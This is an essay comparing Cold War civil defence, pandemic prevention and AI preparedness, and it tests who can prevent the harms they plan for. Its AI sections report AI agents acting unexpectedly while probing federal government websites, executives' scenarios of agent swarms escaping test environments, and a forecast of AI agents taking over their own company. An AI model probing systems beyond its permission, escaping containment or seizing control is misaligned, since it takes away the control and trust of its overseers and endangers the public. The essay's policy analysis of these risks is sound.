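James Holton, FEMA's director of public affairs, told Zuckerman that critics said everyone must prevent nuclear war but wouldn't take the next step and say, "But if there is one…" The agency agreed that a nuclear war would be an unparalleled disaster, but said that preparations could change the number of survivors by tens of millions. Another FEMA official, Russell Clanahan, admitted in The Harvard Crimson's *The Civil Defense Solution* that the plan wasn't perfect, but said the alternative was to do nothing and "let people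 die needlessly".

Thompson partly accepted this. Two Conservative MPs had calculated that effective measures might cut British deaths from about 35 million to 20 million, and he granted, with some sarcasm, that 15 million lives was a substantial number. If the MPs were right, then counting deaths alone, civil defence would do more harm than good only if it made war more than 1.75 times as likely (35 divided by 20). Few people would expect a booklet and some sandbags to raise the risk that much. But the MPs had in mind a much larger programme than the booklet, and Thompson didn't think any practicable measure would have more than a marginal effect. If shelters saved only one in twenty of the people who would otherwise die, making war about 5% more likely would cancel the benefit.

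The official reasons for civil defence also changed in a way that helped its critics. In 1961 President Kennedy presented it as insurance, a rationale that commits a government to very little. Blanchard (1985) points out in *American Civil Defense 1945* that this rationale gives no guide to how large the premium should be, and later governments used it to justify much smaller budgets. In 1978 President Carter issued a directive that made civil defence part of America's nuclear strategy, with the aim of strengthening deterrence, and Reagan kept this policy. After that, critics who said that evacuation plans were a way of fighting a war could cite the government's own stated purposes.

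Blanchard worked for FEMA, and believed that civil defence could save tens of millions of lives. He blamed its failure on politics, not technology.

### Refusals, budgets and exercises

The doctors' best-known refusal concerned beds for soldiers. The US Defense Department had about 18,000 military hospital beds and wanted civilian hospitals to pledge 50,000 more, in case a large war abroad sent home more wounded than it could treat. According to *This Date in UCSF History* (1982), in the University of California, San Francisco campus newspaper Synapse, PSR said the scheme was meant for casualties of a limited nuclear war, while the department said it was planning for a conventional war. The department's spokesman conceded, however, that it would be absurd to deny that nuclear weapons might be used. The Association of the United States Army's *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care*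 (1982) warned that without a plan thousands of wounded soldiers might die untreated.

The University of California and San Francisco General Hospital did not adopt the scheme, but 433 other hospitals had pledged nearly 36,000 beds by the spring of 1982, more than 70% of what the department wanted. The refusals drew attention to PSR's argument but did not come close to stopping the programme.

The evacuation plans met more resistance. Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982) described how Cambridge, Massachusetts, led cities and counties in rejecting relocation as deceptive and unworkable, and in teaching residents about the effects of nuclear war instead. By June 1982, 39 local governments had refused, including New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Houston. They were a small share of the 3,135 places for which FEMA wanted plans, but they included several of the largest.

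Indifference was a bigger problem. GAO found that most local governments helped planners collect information but then did little to make the plans usable. By the end of fiscal 1983, planners had finished 1,489 basic plans, but only five covered any of the 30 most populous risk areas. They had completed none of the fuller plans for maintaining food supplies, policing and essential industry after people had moved. Virginia had assigned some of its counties to receive evacuees from Maryland and Washington, DC, with almost no coordination between the three. GAO attributed most of this to a lack of money, staff and interest. This fits an earlier survey in *Crisis Relocation* (Nehnevajsa, 1975), which found that most Americans supported relocation planning, but only passively.

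Funding followed a similar pattern. Reagan proposed a seven-year programme costing $4.2 billion, but FEMA received only $147.9 million of the $252.3 million it requested for 1983 and $169 million of the $253.5 million it requested for 1984. Opponents had told Congress that the programme was part of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war. The House Appropriations Committee's reason was more practical, as it favoured a greater civil defence effort but didn't believe that crisis relocation would work.

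Even so, spending rose in both years, by about 6% and 9% after inflation according to Blanchard. Congress had also been cutting civil defence requests long before the protests. In 1951 it granted less than $32 million of the $403 million that the first civil defence agency had requested. The movement of the 1980s may have prevented a large increase, but civil defence had never been popular in Congress.

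From 1983 FEMA moved towards plans that covered hurricanes, chemical spills and reactor accidents as well as war, and relocation became less of a priority. The White House budget office later proposed cutting civil defence funding from $181 million to $119 million, which apparently meant ending the relocation programme. The Heritage Foundation protested in *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* Planning for many kinds of disaster was easier to defend, and it didn't depend on anyone's view of nuclear strategy.

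Local councils in Britain stopped a national exercise by refusing to take part. Hard Rock, planned for autumn 1982, would have been the country's largest civil defence exercise since the 1960s. By October 1981 four county councils, Cleveland, Derbyshire, South Yorkshire and West Yorkshire, had declined to take part, according to Hansard (1981), the record of Parliament. Subterranea Britannica's *Civil Defence in the 1980s* says that about half the councils eventually refused, most of them self-declared nuclear-free zones. The exact number is uncertain because, according to ministers in Hansard's *Operation Hard Rock*, the government kept no central record of how boroughs and districts had responded.

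On July 14, 1982, the home secretary, William Whitelaw, postponed the "Hard Rock" civil defence exercise. He told Parliament that he wasn't satisfied with local planning and was considering changes to the regulations (Hansard, 1982). Newspapers said a council boycott backed by CND had forced him to do it, according to Statewatch's *"Hard Rock" civil defence exercise cancelled* (1991). The boycott embarrassed the government, but it also led to new regulations in 1983 that required councils to plan and to take part in exercises.

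### Whether the plans helped the disarmament movement

Thompson expected civil defence to backfire. He thought officials were reluctant to send *Protect and Survive* to every home because alarmed readers might unite in favour of peace. Civilresistance.info's *Edward P. Thompson* says his pamphlet, which adapted the booklet's title, gave considerable impetus to the revived disarmament movement of the 1980s. Salisbury CND's *Protest and Survive* (2024) also says the pamphlet helped to start the revival, but Salisbury CND is part of that movement.

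The booklet only partly explains the protests. Most of Thompson's pamphlet is about cruise missiles, which would have given people a reason to protest even without any civil defence advice. The American campaign for a "freeze" on building nuclear weapons had a similarly broad cause. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) describes it as the public's reaction to the Reagan administration's nuclear posture in general. The physicist Frank von Hippel had joined the campaign himself. The evacuation plans probably helped by giving campaigners something concrete to mock. Journalists mocked them too, and Time's *Dig a Hole* said that many of FEMA's ideas seemed "starkly irrational". The movement grew, but cruise missiles still arrived in Britain in 1983.

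That year Reagan also announced a research programme to defend the country against Soviet missiles, which critics called "Star Wars". Von Hippel and Kurokawa say he was responding to public concern. The announcement probably took some momentum from the freeze campaign, as did politicians who ran on a freeze and then supported weaker versions of it. So two kinds of protection seem to have had opposite effects. Telling people to hide behind old doors made the danger vivid and the government look foolish, while the promise of a missile defence let Reagan offer safety without a freeze. There is only one example of each, but they suggest that an implausible plan may harm prevention less than an impressive one, because it is less reassuring.

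Sweden shows that a country can keep shelters and support disarmament at the same time. It built shelters throughout the Cold War and still has about 64,000, with room for around seven million people. In the same period it gave up its plans for a nuclear bomb, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and became a prominent advocate of disarmament. Alva Myrdal, who led its delegation to the Geneva disarmament talks, shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize. Thompson recommended the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's figures on nuclear arsenals, and the Swedish government had founded that institute.

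Sweden's example shows that the critics' argument depends on who is planning, though it doesn't show that shelters helped the cause of disarmament. Nobody could reasonably suspect Sweden of building shelters so that it could start a nuclear war. Its government was preparing for other countries' decisions, whereas the American and British governments were preparing people for the possible results of their own decisions.

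### Preventing pandemics at the source

Public-health planners usually talk about prevention, preparedness and response, in that order. Prevention, in the strictest sense, means stopping a new pathogen from reaching people at all. Most new human viruses come from animals, and their crossing into people is called spillover. Governments can make spillover rarer by slowing the clearance of tropical forests, controlling trade in wild animals and improving hygiene on farms. Preparedness includes disease surveillance, laboratories, trained staff, stockpiles and the ability to make vaccines quickly. Response means using these during an outbreak.

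The word "prevention" is ambiguous here too. A doctor who isolates the first ten patients has responded to an outbreak but may have prevented a pandemic. Much of the argument is about whether that should count as prevention.

Bernstein and colleagues objected in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (Science Advances, 2022) that prominent plans for future pandemics concentrated on detecting and containing new diseases, which means acting only after people have fallen ill. They proposed better monitoring of spillover, better control of the wildlife trade and much less deforestation. They estimated that these measures would cost about $20 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the value of the lives lost in an average year to new viruses from animals, so the spending would pay for itself if it prevented 5% of the deaths.

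Other estimates are of the same order. Dobson and colleagues (*Science*, 2020) estimated that a similar set of measures would cost $22 billion to $31 billion a year. The World Bank's *Putting Pandemics Behind Us* (2022) estimated $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year for prevention that coordinates work on human, animal and environmental health, compared with about $30.1 billion a year for preparedness.

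These comparisons show more convincingly that prevention would be cheap than that it would work. The losses are averages over many decades, in which a few terrible pandemics account for most of the deaths, and nobody has measured how far a given cut in deforestation reduces the chance of the next one. The low break-even point partly offsets this uncertainty. The World Bank's two figures also aren't alternatives, because a world that spent $11 billion on prevention would still need most of the $30 billion in case prevention failed.

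Preparedness planners reply that spillover happens too often and in too many places to prevent entirely. Surveillance and vaccines also work against pathogens from any source, including a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. In a 2018 commentary in Nature, Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen argued against expensive surveys of animal viruses intended to predict the next pandemic. They recommended watching for infections in the human populations most at risk, because animals carry an enormous number of viruses and very few will ever spread among people. This is a strong argument against prediction but a much weaker one against protecting forests, which doesn't require knowing which virus is dangerous.

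Some preventive work carries risks of its own. In 2023 the US aid agency ended a $125 million programme to collect and study unknown animal viruses, after critics warned that collecting them could start an outbreak.

Spending plans since COVID-19 have favoured preparedness and response. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, about 63% of it on vaccines, treatments and tests. Congress never provided the full amount. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened in 2022 with prevention in its formal remit, but its first grants, $338 million in 2023, went mainly to surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 that commits them to do more about prevention, including where people and animals meet, but it came with no large budget for this.

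There is only weak evidence that preparedness has crowded out prevention at the source. Prevention had little money before COVID-19, and preparedness has received far less than the World Bank's $30 billion a year. Both suffer when governments lose interest after an emergency. The imbalance also has more ordinary causes. Drug companies and health ministries know how to ask for vaccine money, forests and farms usually belong to other ministries, and voters cannot see which pandemics were prevented by protecting forests.

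### Where AI fits

Companies choose to build AI, as governments chose to build nuclear weapons, so the critics' question of why anyone should be allowed to create the danger is as fair for AI as it was for cruise missiles. But the American government owned the bombs and wrote the evacuation plans, while an AI emergency office would mostly be planning for what private companies build. That office would be only partly in Sweden's position if its government could regulate those companies, and much closer to it in a country with no leading developer.

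Thompson's claim that planning makes the event more likely also carries over, since companies that trust society's defences might release riskier models.

The harms AI could cause vary more in how survivable they are than those of nuclear war or pandemics. A wave of attacks on hospital computers is like the radiation accidents for which the College of Physicians wanted doctors to train. A hostile system far more capable than people would be closer to the nuclear war for which it thought planning futile, or worse. The college gave different advice for different harms in one paper, which is a good model for an AI proposal. Much of the world's pandemic preparedness would apply directly to an engineered pandemic.

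**Who bears the burden of protection.** Civil defence plans called for hospitals to give up beds, small towns to take in evacuees and taxpayers to fund it all. Preventing spillover would place much of the burden on farmers, traders and poorer countries with tropical forests. Since everyone would benefit, it is reasonable for richer countries to pay them. With AI, the burden of prevention would instead fall first on some of the world's most valuable companies, while the burden of preparedness would fall on hospitals, utilities and local governments that didn't build the technology.

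These institutions also have less power to protest than British councils had in 1982. The Hard Rock exercise needed the councils, so they could stop it by refusing to take part, with no immediate loss to their residents. A hospital that refused to prepare for AI-assisted attacks would put its own patients at risk, and no AI developer would have to change its plans.

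## Check who is speaking and what power they have to prevent harm

What a plan implies depends on who is planning, as with Swedish and British civil defence. The same advice on AI-assisted attacks should therefore be read differently if it comes from an AI company rather than a hospital.

Suppose people who live beside a fuel depot receive a leaflet telling them which way to run if it catches fire. This is ordinary advice if it comes from the fire brigade, but if it comes from the firm that stores the fuel, residents have reason to ask whether the firm could move the tanks, whether any leak would be bad enough for it to empty them, and who is paying for the sirens.

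The first of three checks on anyone who talks about AI preparedness is whether they can prevent the harm. A developer can hold back its own model but not a rival's, so it may be able to prevent some harms but not others.

People who could stop something should also commit to a condition for stopping it, so the second check is whether the speaker has done so. A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to take a stated action. An example is "we will not release this model until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards." "We take safety seriously" doesn't qualify because it includes no condition or action. It also matters who decides whether the condition has been met, and whether the speaker can change it.

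The third check is who would pay for the proposed protection, provide the staff time, deal with the disruption, and bear the losses if the protection fails.

Advice can still be right when the speaker does badly on these checks. The route in the depot's leaflet may be the best way out, and the neighbours should learn it whoever printed it. The checks only help them decide what else to ask for.

### A charity with a say over an AI company

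In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba sets out the OpenAI Foundation's plans for what he calls AI resilience. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Zaremba writes that the company's early team thought AI would benefit society mainly if researchers solved alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The team now considers alignment critical but only one part of the task.

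The programme starts with four areas:

- Bio-resilience covers engineered pandemics. The Foundation wants to make it harder for attackers to get expertise, equipment and materials, to spot outbreaks earlier, and to improve protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medicines that work against many pathogens.
- Cyber-resilience is mainly for important organisations that can't afford the defences large companies buy.
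- AI model safety covers independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies have deployed them safely, and alignment research.
- The work on young people will begin with independent research on how AI affects their learning, development and relationships.

So the programme includes work to prevent harm as well as to clean up afterwards. Work on engineered pandemics includes stopping an attack before it happens, though it doesn't change the AI model. Work on model safety comes closest to prevention in the strict sense, because an evaluator who finds that a model deceives its testers gives the developer a reason not to release it.

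The Foundation's spending on AI resilience is easy to overstate. Zaremba writes that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. In a footnote, he gives two larger figures, more than $1 billion over the next year across several programmes and $25 billion "in the years ahead" for AI resilience and disease research together. He doesn't divide the $25 billion between the two, so it can't be cited as a budget for AI resilience. The disease side had announced $100 million in grants in April 2026, and Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September. These are early grants and a poor guide to the eventual split. Zaremba also doesn't break down the $130 million by area, so readers can't tell how much goes to model safety and how much to the other three areas.

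### Fire, electricity and the option of not building

Zaremba justifies the programme by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Fire kept people warm but also burned down their cities, until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Electricity came to Manhattan in 1882 and brought fires and electrocutions. He credits insulated wires, circuit breakers, the National Electrical Code and independent testers such as Underwriters Laboratories with making electricity safe enough for a child to flip a switch.

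Zaremba writes that cities debated whether to abandon electricity entirely, but he thinks they were right not to, and he doesn't raise the same possibility for AI. He says AI "is following the same trajectory", and when he warns that the outcome isn't guaranteed, he means that AI might not become safe and beneficial. He assumes that AI will be developed and spread, but not that catastrophe will follow.

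The history of electricity supports more restriction than he infers from it. In 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, touched a live wire and died on a pole in Manhattan in front of a crowd. The mayor ordered companies to take down unsafe overhead lines. They went to court and lost, and city crews then cut the wires down, leaving parts of New York dark. The city kept electricity but refused to allow a dangerous way of supplying it until the companies changed their method. An AI equivalent would be for a government to bar a particular kind of model or training run until its developer showed it was safe.

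Early electrical accidents were also small enough to learn from. Each killed a few people, and engineers could study it and improve the next installation. This method works for many AI harms, including most cyberattacks, but it would not work for a first accident that leaves nobody alive to write safety rules.

Zaremba says the critical difference is speed, because people had millennia to build resilience to fire and decades for electricity, but have only years for AI. He concludes that they must build the defences alongside the technology. His argument supports slowing development equally well, and OpenAI is one of the few organisations that can do that. Executives at several AI companies have told Axios that AI is as inevitable as the internet was, but that claim is more plausible for the industry as a whole than for a company's own next training run.

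### How the Foundation does on the checks

Most charities that fund pandemic defences have no power over the source of the danger, but the OpenAI Foundation has a good deal. Under the restructuring that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Zaremba doesn't mention these powers, so a reader could easily mistake the Foundation for an ordinary donor.

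He also doesn't name any condition under which the Foundation would use them. But OpenAI itself has triggers in its Preparedness Framework, and one of them led to its August pause over Astra.

OpenAI paused again on September 25, halting training of its latest models hours after it disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quoted its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. The company added that it expected to have to pause again. It resumed four weeks later, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

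Few other speakers on AI preparedness can point to anything like this. But the people who must be confident that the models meet the standard are OpenAI's own. Liu Xiaojie (2026), writing about the August pause for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that sceptics asked what evidence of this outsiders would see. Some wondered whether companies might use safety pauses to explain away disappointing training runs. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a pause from a genuine one.

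Liu's other figures make the cynical reading a little less likely. Investors were already unhappy that OpenAI's revenue, $6.7 billion in the second quarter, was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, so it was a bad time to delay future models for show. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched, which means the company was putting its own resources into protection.

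The Foundation does well on cost too, since it is paying to protect hospitals and others who didn't build the technology. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the company has also promised $1 billion for cyberdefence, starting with operators of essential services in the United States. That is about two weeks of OpenAI's second-quarter revenue. Some of it will come as AI tools, and a utility that relies on them may later become a paying customer.

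The Foundation's finances give two reasons for caution. Its wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, which was about a quarter of the company at the time of the restructuring. Its budget for protecting people from AI therefore grows when OpenAI does, and so does the amount it stands to lose by using its power to stop a release.

The other reason is the company's lobbying. Zaremba praises the role of independent testing in the history of electricity and wants independent institutions to evaluate AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, as saying that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits, including one in Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting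 serious incidents. Voluntary safeguards are welcome, but the electrical code protected people largely because cities and states made it law.

### Planning for the day after

On October 9, 2026, two weeks after the September pause, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) broke the story that AI executives were privately planning for a public revolt after a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

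Curi reported that many leading AI researchers and executives thought a major incident was inevitable, and that many industry insiders expected one in the next six to 12 months. Some retellings merged these two claims. She didn't say how many people were in either group or how sure they were. OpenAI told her that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable" but help it prepare. This doesn't contradict her story, because a company can prepare for an event without predicting it, even if many of its staff privately expect it.

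The companies were testing worst cases, but Curi wrote that their preparations focused on educating members of Congress. The executives believed that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, and they wanted to shape the laws that leaders would turn to after the first catastrophe. They assumed that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly but would struggle because Congress might lack the expertise, the economy depended on building AI infrastructure, and too many dangerous models were already free to download. The companies could also use all three obstacles as arguments against a shutdown.

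Whether the companies could prevent the event depends on what it is. Curi gave two examples, a swarm of AI agents breaking out of a company's test environment and an attacker finding new uses for models that are already available. A developer has a great deal of control over its own test environment, but the attacker is harder to stop. In a recent campaign against South Korean financial institutions, a hacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. Anthropic could perhaps have refused that request, but it had no control over the tools used in the theft.

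Curi described no condition under which the companies would stop to avoid the event. Anthropic, which declined to comment to her, announced a narrower condition that same day. It would give none of its internal evaluations live internet access until it had confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably caught models reaching outside systems. This condition is concrete and bears directly on the escaping swarm, though Anthropic again judges for itself when it has been met.

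The political planning does worst when judged by who would bear the losses from an attack, because it protects the companies' position in Washington while the losses would fall on households and utilities. OpenAI's funding for cyberdefence would help those households and utilities, and it should be judged separately from the political planning even though OpenAI does both.

### What critics and defenders made of it

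Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) predicted that once Americans associated AI with infrastructure collapse, "no amount of prep work will save these companies from being ...". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, connected the story to a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development. He also cited reports that Anthropic had been building a system to monitor protest movements opposed to AI. In his view, the companies saw the public as a problem to manage.

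In *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, Herbst (2026) objects that the executives expected the event and had already worked out its politics. But he rejects the idea that the fear is a sales pitch. He cites Vishal Maini, formerly of Google DeepMind, who said that when he joined, the company didn't permit staff to discuss human extinction publicly. That would be a strange rule for a firm that found the subject good for business. Herbst thinks the companies can't stop because each is afraid of what the others would do. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop some of its work for a few weeks, but nobody has tested whether one would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

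In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a late-September Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that the companies are more comfortable talking about unproven threats than about AI in warfare or the hacking incidents that have already happened. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

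The best defence of the companies is that they know the most. Outsiders couldn't have known in August that Astra might be able to carry out novel attacks on well-defended systems, because they didn't have the model. If executives expect a disaster within a year, saying nothing would be much worse than preparing. Briefing legislators beforehand is also reasonable, since laws that Congress writes in a panic are often bad. The Patriot Act, which greatly widened American surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

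This defence works better for public warnings than for private planning. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei said on the record that he expected his company's systems to become "quite scary" in the next six months to a year. A hospital administrator could act on that warning, although it isn't very specific. The same administrator got nothing from scenarios that reached the public through a journalist. The companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing the scenarios, sharing them with utilities and banks, and letting Congress hear from people who don't work for an AI company.

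A forecast can also lead to different advice depending on who makes it. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises an interview with Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute. Christiano thought AI agents might plausibly take over their own company, and then much more, within the same six to 12 months. This would be far worse than a blackout, and he was less certain of it. He offered it as a reason to act very quickly to stop what would cause it. Christiano can't halt a training run himself, so he can do little more than warn people, whereas an executive with the same fear has other options.

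### Governments that could say no

The fire brigade in the leaflet example may have more power than it seems. The London Fire Brigade issues the certificates that petrol stations need to store fuel, so a resident who got its leaflet could fairly ask why it had certified the depot. To the extent that governments can regulate AI, people could likewise ask those planning for AI emergencies why they allowed the risk.

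In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal agency the Biden administration created in 2023, evaluates models that some companies submit voluntarily. If CAISI publishes advice on preparing for AI incidents, it is speaking mostly as an adviser, since it can report a danger but developers can decline to take part. Congress and the president have far more power. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" and sees no need for new rules. An emergency plan from his administration would therefore come from a government that could restrict developers but had chosen not to, and had not said what would change that decision.

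A bill in Congress would change some of this. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the 269-page GAAIA, which would give CAISI a budget of $100 million a year and have it license outside auditors. Developers of the most advanced models would have to hire one. Illinois recently passed a law that has auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Under GAAIA, they would also judge whether the company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risks. The main weakness of OpenAI's pauses is that OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and GAAIA would take it away from the developer. But an adverse finding only works as a stopping condition if somebody has to act on it.

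The European Commission both urges preparedness and regulates AI. Its Preparedness Union Strategy, published in March 2025, encouraged households to keep enough essential supplies for at least 72 hours in case of emergencies, including cyberattacks. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act is due to let the Commission ask a company to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the European market and fine it for refusing. If a cyberattack using such a model then cut off Europeans' water, the Commission would have urged households to prepare for a harm that it had some power to prevent.

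The Act gives the European Commission real power, but only over part of the problem. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when an agent might escape, and European officials can't order a halt to training in California. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetical operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which obliges its developer to assess and reduce the dangers. But crossing this threshold doesn't require the developer to stop, and the Commission is allowed, but never obliged, to withdraw a model.

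Developers pay for their own assessments and risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and households pay for the bottled water they store. When a European official tells people to store water, they can ask which model the Commission would withdraw, and on what evidence.

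## Judge whether preparedness is easier to sell

Few people object when a European official tells them to store water, but a developer would fight an order to withdraw its model. Defenders of preparedness often use contrasts like this to argue that a campaigner with little time should ask for a response plan before asking for limits on AI companies.

Whether preparedness is easier to sell depends on who has to agree, and it does well with some people and badly with others. Survey respondents can support it without giving anything up. Voters have one ballot for dozens of issues, legislators have to find the money, and a president can sometimes act alone.

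### Republicans and extreme weather

The best evidence for the claim comes from climate policy. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025), in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024. They paired each question about adaptation with one about mitigation. They matched tougher building codes with stricter regulation of heavy emitters, and compulsory weather insurance for businesses in risky areas with a tax on emitters. They also asked about tax credits and research funding for both adaptation and mitigation.

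Half of the participants read adaptation questions that mentioned only extreme weather. The other half read the same questions with an added phrase attributing the weather to human-induced climate change. Everyone then answered identical questions about mitigation.

| Outcome | What the adaptation questions mentioned | Adaptation | Mitigation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, from 1 to 7 | Extreme weather only | 4.60 | 4.22 | 0.26 for adaptation |
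| Beliefs, from 1 to 7 | Climate change as well | 4.34 | 4.23 | 0.07 for adaptation |
| Support for policies, from 1 to 7 | Extreme weather only | 4.59 | 4.18 | 0.28 for adaptation |
| Support for policies, from 1 to 7 | Climate change as well | 4.23 | 4.17 | 0.04, not significant |
| Intended behaviour, from 1 to 5 | Extreme weather only | 2.79 | 2.99 | 0.15 for mitigation |
| Intended behaviour, from 1 to 5 | Climate change as well | 2.67 | 2.96 | 0.22 for mitigation |

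The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary, and researchers usually call a gap of 0.2 standard deviations small. So Republicans preferred adaptation policies only modestly, and only when the questions left out climate change. The preference came mostly from the two-thirds of the sample who identified strongly with the party. Among the others, the gap in policy support was small enough to be due to chance, even with the extreme-weather wording.

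The results for behaviour were the opposite. Participants said they were more likely to buy efficient light bulbs or green electricity than sandbags or extra insurance. Bayes and colleagues speculate that people see light bulbs as a way to save money and sandbags as an expense. This matters for AI because a hospital board that has to pay for its own defences is more like a person buying sandbags than a person approving of a government policy.

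Leaving climate change out of the adaptation questions barely changed support for mitigation, at least in one survey. But everyone answered those questions first, so the experiment can't show whether answering them at all affected that support.

*Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2026) reports a second experiment that repeated the first and added Democrats. The results for Republicans replicated. The wording made no difference to Democrats, who supported mitigation more than adaptation. A campaigner who switched from mitigation to adaptation would therefore gain some Republicans but offer Democrats the policy they support less.

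Bayes and colleagues also warn that if Republicans back adaptation only when nobody connects the weather to climate change, the wording that wins them over may make it harder to build support for cutting emissions. They want research on reducing climate scepticism to continue alongside research on promoting adaptation.

Their explanation for the Republican preference gives critics of preparedness a reason to worry. Conservative think tanks campaigned against emission cuts for years but were less hostile to adaptation. The paper cites a study of blog posts by sceptical think tanks in the United States and Germany, which found writers recommending adaptation over mitigation because it avoided harm to the economy. So adaptation was easier to sell partly because opponents of prevention were already promoting it. Technology companies that use "resilience" as an argument against regulation are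 doing much the same.

The explanation also suggests that the advantage may not carry over to AI. Adaptation did better among Republicans largely because mitigation had become a partisan cause. Adaptation also suited conservative ideas of self-reliance, and Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis in Florida and Greg Abbott in Texas paid for resilience projects without acknowledging a need to address climate change. Limits on AI have no comparable partisan history, and many Republicans favour them. If President Trump's opposition makes them a partisan issue, preparedness may gain the same advantage.

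The AI equivalent of leaving out climate change would be a plan for blackouts or cyberattacks that doesn't mention AI. Leaving AI out would be harmless and probably sensible when a hospital is buying generators, since it needs power whatever caused the outage. But voters who never hear that an AI model made an attack easier have no reason to ask what its developer could have done.

### Approval that wins no votes

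Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience but think it is the harder of the two to achieve. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they suspect it seems unappealing because many decision makers would have to work together, which they call a "tough sell" in the United States. Congress would have to pass laws and find money. Agencies would have to cooperate, build early-warning systems and quickly inform the people who run hospitals and power grids. Decades of accumulating procedures and veto points have left the federal government bad at this kind of work.

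Restricting a few companies is simpler. The president could do it alone, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry. Kapoor and Narayanan add that such restrictions are "morally satisfying", because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

This reverses the usual claim, and it comes from people who would like the usual claim to be true. But they only suspect it and don't test it. Their point about tractability also depends on a president who wants to act, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage.

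*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) offers better evidence on how voters treat preparedness. It compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. It followed each county over time, so lasting differences between counties didn't affect the result.

Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on votes, but Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage over the next presidential term and about $15 in the long run. On these figures, a president who moved $27 million from preparedness to relief would gain about 1,000 votes and give up some $400 million of avoided damage. The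 $15 is an average, and further projects might prevent less damage per dollar than the most urgent ones did.

Federal spending followed the votes, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations. Voters responded about as much to relief paid two or three years before an election as to relief paid in the last year, so short memories weren't the main cause. Large preparedness projects did no better with voters than small ones. Relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, won votes, but collective relief such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded more spending of that kind. Most AI preparedness, from screening DNA orders to hardening a power grid, is also collective.

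A shock can get preparedness funded, but mostly against a repeat of that shock. In the same data, total federal preparedness spending rose to $3.55 a person in the three years before the 2004 election because of new grants to fire departments, most of them connected with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Over the same period, spending on preparing for hurricanes, floods and earthquakes fell to 53 cents a person, from $1.59 before the previous election. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

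Voters didn't punish preparedness either, which fits a later survey. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to split $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median participant gave preparedness 48%, although the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010. Some participants first read that earlier investment could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Participants who read nothing about costs gave preparedness $44 million on average, and those who read about Katrina gave about $5 million more. The effect was similar across party lines.

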